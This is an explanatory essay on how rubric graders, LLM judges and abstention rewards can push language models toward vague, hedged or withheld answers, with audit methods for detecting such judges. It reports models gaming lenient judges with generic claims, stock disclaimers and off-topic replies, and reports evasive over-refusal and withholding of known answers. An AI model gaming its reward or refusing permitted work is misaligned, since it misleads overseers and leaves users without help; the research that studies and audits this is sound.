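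Critics can also play safe by being vague. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) reports that critics trained on a language model's preferences between critiques often wrote thorough analyses but vague suggestions for improvement, which may leave the writer with little to act on.

Users' dislike of false alarms also pushes critics to report fewer faults. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about automated code review, reports that asking GPT-5 for every possible issue catches more bugs but raises more false alarms than asking only for serious ones. OpenAI chose what it calls "high-signal settings" for a later code reviewer. That is sensible for busy programmers, who may stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong. But if the same reviewer supplied a training reward, the model would not be penalized for faults the reviewer left out.

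### How HealthBench takes points off

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known test that scores answers with rubrics. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, with positive points for things an answer should do and negative points for things it should not. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets.

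The scoring rule in Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, which uses HealthBench's criteria and points as a training reward, amounts to

$$R = \frac{G - L}{P}$$

where $G$ is the number of points the answer gains, $L$ is the number it loses and $P$ is the total of all the positive points available.

Here is an invented rubric for the question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin. One specific answer advises against combining them, explains the bleeding risk and recommends paracetamol, but gives a wrong maximum dose. A second is identical but gives no dose. The generic answer is "Some painkillers can cause bleeding in people who take blood thinners, so check with your doctor or pharmacist first."

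| Criterion | Specific, wrong dose | Specific, no dose | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against the combination (+8) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of bleeding (+5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Names a safer painkiller (+4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist (+3) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives a wrong dose (−9) | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Score (total divided by 20) | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

The generic answer ties with the specific one that contains an error, and it would win if the penalty were 10 points. This result may be fair, since too much paracetamol can damage the liver. But the rubric gives no points for a correct dose, so mentioning one can lower the score but never raise it, and the best answer is a specific one that leaves out the dose. If a correct dose earned 4 points, a model should include one only when it has more than a 69% chance of being correct.

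Rubrics also differ in how far a penalty can lower the score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a common rubric that replaces any negative score with 0, so an answer full of errors ties with an empty one. In *EvoRubric* (2026), scores can fall to −1, so a bad enough attempt would score below an empty answer. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, is harsher still, because one confirmed "pitfall" cancels the credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion. Under that rule, if the wrong dose counted as a pitfall, the answer with that dose would score 0 and the generic answer would keep its 0.40.

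### Points for generic statements

The table assumes that the judge applies each criterion strictly. If a lenient judge also decided that the generic answer advises against the combination, that answer's score would double to 0.80.

Fan and Yoon found that judges are often this lenient. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions and gave no schedule, but the judge still awarded the points.

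They then tested this on 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. For each answer, GPT-5.5 deleted everything that met a particular criterion and left the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the points in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, the judges awarded the points in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. The required content made a difference, but much less than it should have. GPT-5.5 may have missed some of the content it was supposed to delete, though probably not often enough to explain why the judges still awarded the points so often.

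Judges like these can give a vague answer many of the positive points with little risk of a penalty. This favours saying less, mainly because the judges award points for content that isn't there, and removing the penalties would not fix that.

The way a rubric combines its criteria can also favour vagueness. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) scores advice on teaching students with challenging behaviour, and its criteria describe alternative approaches to the same problem. Its developers worried that requiring answers to meet several criteria "could favor broad and abstract responses", so an answer needs to meet only one.

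Rubrics can also reward unfounded confidence. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics written by language models on questions that the available evidence cannot settle. In one case, an answer that gave a definite probability of 0.0% scored 64 points higher than an honest, more cautious answer.

### What training against rubrics did

Several teams found that training against a rubric made answers longer. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the average answer grew from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make the model write less of it.

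The 4-billion-parameter model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* learned to write medical answers four times as long as before. Its coverage of HealthBench's criteria for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

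These long answers could still leave out what mattered most. The team edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the training reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. A model could therefore raise its reward by dropping its main advice and adding a medical term. A version trained to write answers 42% shorter did almost as badly on the physicians' criteria, at 27.1, so length was not the main problem.

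*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. After training, the model's answers were much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Three strong judges compared its medical answers with the original model's. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

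The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, and less than 9% on correctness and things it should avoid. HealthBench is somewhat more balanced, at 76% and 22.5%. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way to get it wrong.

Such rubrics also encourage caveats. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that 8.4% of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics was on safety statements, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. A model can earn those points by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer. It would then sound more cautious because the rubric rewards disclaimers, not because it penalizes errors.

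### Removing the penalty

None of these experiments varies only the size of the penalty and measures the effect on length, hedging and detail. Mahmoud and colleagues trained with rubrics that had no negative points, and they suggest adding some as a next step.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether penalties make a model say less. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice, once on rubrics with pitfall criteria, which describe mistakes to avoid, and once on rubrics without them. Both versions scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The penalties evidently had little effect on the overall score, but one version could still have made fewer errors and covered less.

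*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a second comparison, between models trained with and without "failure clauses". Each clause names a mistake that cancels all the credit for a group of related criteria. The models had almost the same coverage with and without the clauses, at 35.0 and 34.9. A fairly harsh penalty therefore did not make the model cover less of the rubric, though coverage doesn't measure how firmly it stated its advice.

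Gunjal and colleagues suspect that their pitfalls had little effect because a language model wrote them and could not predict which mistakes the trained model would make. Some pitfalls may also have been poorly suited to rewarding shorter answers. One published example, about a patient whose blood is too acidic, takes off a point if the answer does not mention the risks of correcting this too quickly, so a model can avoid the penalty only by saying more.

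## Refusals and "I don't know"

A model can usually avoid penalties for harmful or false answers by not answering. Whether training teaches it to do this depends mostly on how the judge scores a refusal or an "I don't know" compared with a bad answer.

### Raters who rewarded evasion

Anthropic ran into this problem with its early chatbots. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two sets of human choices between pairs of replies. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply. The team trained reward models on both sets, then used those models to train chatbots.

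Many early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team thinks this happened because a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and a model only has to recognise harmful requests to give it, which is easier than learning to be helpful. The trained model's scores fit this explanation. On prompts meant to provoke harm, they were near the top of the range found in the harmlessness data. On ordinary prompts, they were typical of the helpfulness data and probably still had room to rise.

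The team's data collection made things worse. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply at each turn, so models learned from the data what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request well. The team would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. They partly remedied this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, where refusing is unhelpful.

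### Explaining the objection

Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that is never evasive. Their earlier assistant had often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

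The new method used no human labels for harmlessness. A model trained only to be helpful answered a harmful prompt, criticised its answer according to a written principle, and rewrote it. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it first recommended an app. In its rewrite, it advised against hacking because this would invade the neighbour's privacy and could cause legal trouble. The team then trained a new model on such rewritten replies, which were rarely evasive.

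That model then wrote pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and a language model chose the better reply in each pair according to one of 16 principles. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive. The rewritten replies probably account for much of this, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model produces.

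The team also changed the instructions for the people who compared the finished models, telling them to prefer the reply that explained its objection when two replies were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the older type of assistant got lower harmlessness ratings late in its training, which the team suspects was because it had become more evasive. The instructions also favoured the new assistant, so part of its lead over the older type comes from a change in what the raters rewarded.

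The new assistant could still exploit its judge. When the team trained it for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. The stock phrases made the replies longer without adding information, though the replies weren't refusals. The team rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction and accusations, which seemed to help.

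### Safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that this approach was brittle. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when asked how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but replied only that it couldn't help when they asked for the same details in slightly more suspicious words.

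Their replacement, safe completions, scores the reply and ignores whether it counts as a refusal. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ is a safety score from 0 (a severe violation of OpenAI's policy) to 1 (full compliance), and $h$ is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. A reply can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting safer alternatives. Here are some invented scores for a question with both legitimate and dangerous uses.

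| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| General guidance without the dangerous details | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| "I can't help with that." | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The judge multiplies the scores, so a perfectly safe but useless reply gets almost nothing. If the judge added them instead, the bare refusal would get 1.05 and narrowly beat the full instructions.

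The reward still favours vague answers on risky topics, by design. Mistakes by the safety judge could make it favour them on harmless topics too. If the judge wrongly gave a harmless, detailed answer a safety score of 0.5, that answer's reward would be at most 0.5, and the general guidance would get a higher reward.

Yuan and colleagues tested for such effects by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a language model grade the replies. Safe completions made replies to ambiguous requests safer. Safety stayed about the same for other requests, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Among safe replies, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous requests and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones.

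The large rise is less alarming than it sounds, because replacing bare refusals with explanations would produce most of it. The scale gives 1 point to a bare refusal and 2 to a reply that offers only safety information. The small rise for harmless requests is more informative, because it suggests the training didn't make ordinary answers vaguer.

Human reviewers also compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They judged safety without seeing OpenAI's policy.

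| Comparison | Training | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completions | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence. GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less severe. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Other developers have been taking a similar approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of just refusing.

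### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Recent system cards, the reports developers publish on their models' tests, suggest that the newest models seldom refuse harmless requests on most topics. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In some conversations about reducing harm, its replies were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals.

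In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Some refusals now come from separate classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's safeguards pass questions on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch in June, this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the questions passed on were harmless.

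The rate was much higher in some outside tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, the safeguards passed on about 8% of the tasks in one general test, mostly science questions. Another tester reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Readers therefore need to know what the questions were to interpret an over-refusal rate.

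Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. In August it cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, then retrained the classifier. By September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards caught fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

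These blocks are weak evidence of how a training judge affects a model, because the model behind the classifier might have answered. In the June system card, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 itself very rarely over-refused prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

### A reward with three values

On factual questions, abstaining lets a model avoid being wrong. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a training reward that distinguishes abstaining from being wrong.

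| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued | +1 | −1 | −1 | above 0% |
| Three-valued | +1 | 0 | −1 | above 50% |

They trained with GRPO. If a group of sampled answers contains only errors and abstentions, the two-valued reward gives them all −1, so the model learns nothing from that group. With the three-valued reward, the abstentions score above the group's average, so they become more likely.

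The group's average score is above zero when right answers outnumber wrong ones. An abstention scores zero, so it becomes less likely on questions the model usually gets right and more likely on those it usually gets wrong. Nobody has to label in advance which questions the model can answer.

Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on one benchmark of factual questions. They tested both models on that benchmark and three others, with and without documents to consult. The table shows the averages across all four.

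| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | Two-valued | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama, with documents | Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama, without | Two-valued | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, without | Three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | Two-valued | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen, with documents | Three-valued | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |
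| Qwen, without | Two-valued | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, without | Three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Before training, the models abstained on 8% to 16% of questions. Training with the two-valued reward almost eliminated abstention. Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers by 6 to 10 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 29 to 58 points. In all four cases, the three-valued reward is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least 0.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

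Training with the three-valued reward increased right answers as well as abstentions. Llama with documents got 37.7% of questions right before training and more afterward. On comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, right answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while abstentions rose from 10.7% to 14.6%. On a set of questions that almost no version could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the two-valued version got nearly all of them wrong.

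### When abstaining pays too well

A larger reward for abstaining makes a model withhold answers it probably knows. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.5. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. If it has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, it would score $70 - 30 = 40$ points on average by answering them all and 50 by declining them all, but the reader would miss about 70 right answers if it declined.

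Wei and colleagues trained Llama with three different rewards for abstaining and tested it on the benchmark it had trained on, with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 increased abstentions by 8.6 percentage points and reduced right answers by 1.1 points, so about 13% of the extra abstentions replaced a right answer. Raising it again to +0.5 increased abstentions by another 9.7 points and reduced right answers by 6.1 points, so 63% of those extra abstentions replaced a right answer.

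The last version still scored higher on its own reward, at 51.6 points per 100 questions against 49.2 for the version trained with 0. It gained the extra points by declining questions that the other version got right more often than not. Each row comes from one training run, so the exact figures could change, but the pattern is the one expected from the break-even points.

### Training that makes models guess

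Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has the opposite fault, because it rewards right answers and gives nothing for abstaining. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models this way on competition mathematics and tested them on questions that have no answer. All four abstained less after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after.

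In one example, the team deleted a key condition from a problem about consecutive numbers on a blackboard. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

To correct this, the team used o3-mini to make some training problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a condition, and rewarded "I don't know" only on those problems. When 10% of the training problems were replaced with unanswerable ones, Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate rose from 1% to 81% on the unanswerable word problems and to 94% on unanswerable factual questions, also from 1%. Across the four models and five tests of solvable mathematics, accuracy changed by between +2 and −10 percentage points, with mostly small losses.

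The reward had no penalty for errors, so on a solvable problem a wrong answer and "I don't know" both scored zero. But mixing in unanswerable problems works like a penalty when the model can't tell which ones they are. If a share $q$ of the problems is unanswerable, always abstaining scores $q$ on average. Always answering scores $(1-q)p$, where $p$ is the chance of getting a solvable problem right. Abstaining therefore scores higher when $p < q/(1-q)$.

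With 10% unanswerable problems, that threshold is 11%, so the model should still attempt most solvable problems. With 30% it is 43%, and with 50% it is 100%, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart should never answer. Real models can partly tell them apart, so their accuracy fell less. With a 50% mix, Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 45% accuracy on solvable problems, compared with 55% without any unanswerable ones, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 25%, compared with 36%.

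Some of the training problems were also flawed. Two authors checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and found that only 87% were properly unanswerable. A model trained on the rest would be rewarded for declining some problems it could have solved.

The 94% on factual questions is less impressive than it looks, because a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. All five tests of solvable problems were in mathematics, so they don't show whether the trained model still answers factual questions when it knows the answer.

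### Would the model have been right?

The abstention rate alone doesn't show whether a model has become better calibrated or is withholding knowledge. To tell which, evaluators can check how often the model would have been right on the questions it declined. If it would have been right too rarely for the benefit of its correct answers to outweigh the harm of its wrong ones, abstaining was the better choice. Otherwise, readers are losing answers they would have wanted.

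One way to measure the share is to make the model answer anyway, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. Another is to compare two versions of a model and divide the loss in right answers by the rise in abstentions. The first four rows below apply this to the two-valued and three-valued rewards. The last row compares Llama before and after R-Tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. R-Tuning trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it could not answer beforehand.

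| Comparison | Rise in abstentions (percentage points) | Right answers lost, as a share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 36.7 | 21% |
| Llama, without | 48.5 | 12% |
| Qwen, with documents | 45.8 | 22% |
| Qwen, without | 67.7 | 15% |
| R-Tuning on GSM8K | 90.6 | 89% |

The three-valued reward passes easily, since its break-even point is 50%. R-Tuning fails badly. Llama solved 83.0% of the mathematics problems before training, but after R-Tuning it solved only 2.4% and declined 91.3%. When trained with the three-valued reward instead, it solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%.

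R-Tuning learns from labelled examples without a judge, so an error penalty didn't cause these abstentions. They may also have been justified. Llama solved only 16.3% of the problems after similar training without any "I don't know" labels, perhaps because it had learned to give answers without working them out. If R-Tuning did the same harm, the retrained model could no longer solve many of the problems it declined, although the reader lost the answers either way.

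A model can also have low average accuracy on the questions it declines and still know some of the answers. Suppose it declines 100 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on each of 20 and a 5% chance on each of the other 80. It would have been right on 22% of them, the same as Qwen with documents, yet it withheld 18 answers that it almost certainly knew. Researchers could find such cases by sampling many answers to each declined question and looking for questions the model usually gets right. When Wei and colleagues prepared the R-Tuning data, they similarly sampled 256 answers to each training question to find the questions the model never got right.

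## How to detect a judge that rewards saying less

Before training anything, a team can check whether a judge rewards saying less. The audit requires only some answers, edited versions of them and the judge's scores. Later tests are more expensive because they require a training run.

### Rewriting answers to change one feature

To test whether a judge prefers vague answers, a team can have a language model rewrite each answer to be vaguer or more specific, then compare the judge's scores within each pair. These counterfactual pairs are meant to avoid a problem with comparing the average scores of existing vague and specific answers, which is that the two groups may differ in other ways. If the specific answers contain more typos, for example, the comparison also measures how the judge reacts to typos.

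Rewriters also change things they weren't asked to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos. In one test, they had it rewrite a misspelt film review so that it no longer began with a vowel. The reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because the rewrite also corrected the spelling. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the opening vowel had not affected it.

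Their solution is to rewrite twice and ignore the original's score. Let $V(y)$ be a vague rewrite of answer $y$, $S(y)$ a specific rewrite and $R$ the judge's score. The effect of being specific is then

$$R(S(V(y))) - R(V(y))$$

for an answer that was specific to begin with, and $R(S(y)) - R(V(S(y)))$ for one that was vague. GPT-4o has corrected the typos in both of the versions compared, so the corrections cancel out. The result is the average of these differences over many answers. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

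The method matters in practice. On several leading reward models, simple averages suggested a much larger preference for length than double rewriting did.

The rewriter's side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature under test. The first condition is hard to meet when that feature is vagueness, because in both formulas the rewriter produces the specific version from a vague one. It has to supply the details itself and may get some wrong. A judge that penalises errors would then be right to prefer the vague version. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their pairs by double rewriting, so invented details may explain part of the preference they found for vague answers. A team can reduce this risk by checking the specific versions or by giving the rewriter a list of verified facts.

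### Deleting one claim at a time

A deletion test checks whether a judge prefers answers that leave claims out. It requires answers whose claims are already labeled as correct and useful, wrong, or true but irrelevant. Testers delete one claim, repair the grammar if necessary, and have the judge score the answer again.

Suppose a team tests a judge on an answer about ibuprofen and warfarin (the numbers are invented). Deleting the warning about bleeding lowers the score by 0.2 points, and deleting a wrong maximum dose raises it by 1.8. These figures estimate $v$ and $c$ in the break-even formula, which gives a threshold of $1.8/(0.2+1.8)$, or 90%. The team also deletes a remark that warfarin was first sold as rat poison. If that also lowers the score by 0.2 points, the judge gives trivia as much credit as a warning, and a model could replace the warning with trivia without lowering its score.

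The estimate assumes that claims contribute to the score separately and that the deleted claims matter about equally, so a team should average over many deletions. The sample-size formula that Kucia and colleagues used for essay graders gives a rough number of deletions to use.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind on notes of medical consultations. They made 298 pairs of notes by removing a fact established in the conversation, and 202 by adding or altering one. Eight versions of an LLM judge scored the notes against the transcript. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when it contained something added or altered, but in only 50–63% when something was missing (ties counted as half). The version that checked only whether the transcript supported the note, answering yes or no, scored exactly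 50% on omissions. For that judge $v$ is close to zero, so the break-even probability is close to 100%.

Telling the judges to check for completeness too did not help much. With yes-or-no verdicts, they flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the complete ones. These judges answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less accurate, although a Gemini model showed the same asymmetry. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

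The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave models lists of acceptable answers to correct. Two smaller Qwen models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries the researchers had added, but found only 10% and 15% of the correct entries they had removed. A 72-billion-parameter model found 38% of the missing entries, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every list that was already correct.

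Step judges can also miss gaps. In an example from *R-PRM* (2025), a solution that should have tested numbers in order skipped 19 and went on to 23. Two process reward models gave the next step scores of 0.99 and 0.86. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removed the first, last or all steps of solutions and reported how much the scores changed, but not whether they rose or fell. An audit for judges that reward saying less needs both.

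It is hard to delete a fact cleanly. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. In most of the failures, the fact survived somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. If clumsy editing changes a judge's scores, the change could be mistaken for a response to the content.

### Blank and off-topic answers

An audit should also include answers that deserve almost no credit, such as a blank reply, a polite phrase and a good answer to a different question. The first two test step judges, since Cheng and colleagues found that such judges can give high scores to empty replies and "Thank you." Off-topic replies test judges that compare whole answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that one fixed reply, irrelevant to every question, could reach a win rate of 86.5% on a leaderboard that already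 corrected for length.

An off-topic answer used to test a judge that counts claims should be accurate and about a related subject. For example, one model gave facts about immigration law when asked about Leon Wildes. The judge may give such an answer full marks.

Truncated answers are a useful test of a judge only if the cut removes needed content. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 answers that had hit a length limit with 365 that hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol rated the truncated answers slightly higher for completeness (0.81 against 0.78), which the team counted as a failure. But nearly all the truncated answers had finished their advice and then run on into repetition or unrelated text, so little may have been missing. Cutting answers just before a required point would be a fairer test.

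A judge can fail these controls without doing harm in training, because the policy may never produce the answers they test. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against seven LLM judges. Before each run, they measured how often the model produced each type of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it started with the type that had the highest product of those two rates. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right type in only 6 of those runs.

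The team had to plant the worthless answers in the model's earlier training because the model almost never produced them on its own. Short, vague and hedged answers are much more common, so training could reinforce them even if the judge only slightly prefers them. A careful team would therefore also sample the starting policy to see how often it gives such answers, especially on hard questions. In these experiments, the model exploited the judge only on hard problems, where a worthless answer that the judge accepts is often the only one in its group to receive any reward.

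### Separating length from content

When a judge compares whole answers, length can hide what it is rewarding. The best-known correction comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The team fitted a regression that predicts the verdicts:

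$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(a + \phi \tanh(\Delta/s) + b\gamma\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. Because $\tanh$ flattens out, a very large length difference has little more effect than a large one. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. After fitting the regression, the team sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

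When one GPT-4 model was asked to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Developers still use such corrections. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), for example, relies on one built into the benchmark Arena-Hard-v2. In a French chatbot arena, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that adjusting for length and formatting raised the ratings of several concise models, including GPT-5.3, which gained 43 points.

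Correcting for length can itself reward saying less. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and then removed that effect. Limiting the size of the length coefficient $\phi$ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

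Longer answers often contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits an answer's quality into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as trustworthiness, and the amount of information, which does. Setting the lengths equal therefore also removes some of the credit for information. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a median correlation of at least 0.60 for every judge. Yet models that wrote about 520 characters per answer scored no better on average than models that wrote about 230. The judges were giving credit for the criteria an answer met, and length only correlated with that.

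Two answers of the same length can also differ in what they leave out. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compared models' answers with and without a stored note saying the user liked brevity. At the same answer length, the note made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 10 percentage points more likely to miss a critical item, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 6 points more likely. Most of the lost content was missing because the answers were shorter, and correcting for length would have hidden that loss.

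Correcting for length sometimes reverses a result. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), concise answers beat verbose ones by 0.18 on the share of claims that the sources supported. After an adjustment for length, verbose answers led by 0.11. I wouldn't trust either figure much, because each style had only 50 answers, and the instructions largely determined their length, so few concise and verbose answers can have been equally long. Counting how many required points each answer covers would be more informative than adjusting for length.

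### What to record during training

A team should test the policy on a fixed set of questions at regular intervals. It should record the reward and the number of words, steps, supported claims, unsupported claims, hedges and abstentions. The team should worry if the reward rises while the number of supported claims falls, particularly if a score that the policy was not trained on is falling too.

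That second score should measure something different. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* trained with its fast version of VeriScore and evaluated with the original, which runs on different models. Using both guards against the quirks of one version, but both count supported claims, so neither could detect the loss of relevance that GPT-4o's comparisons revealed. The paper had no human check, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

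Counting reasoning steps isn't enough either, because a model can keep writing steps that do nothing. *CRoS* (2026) found that 52% of steps were informative after training on final answers alone, but only 41% and 31% were after training with two rewards that checked whether removing part of the reasoning changed the final answer. The researchers think the models learned to put less useful information in their reasoning, so the final answer depended more on guessing and changed more often whatever was removed. Deletion tests are therefore safer as audits than as rewards.

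### Better knowledge or more silence

A falling error rate is hard to interpret when abstentions are rising. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but also far fewer right ones. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of.

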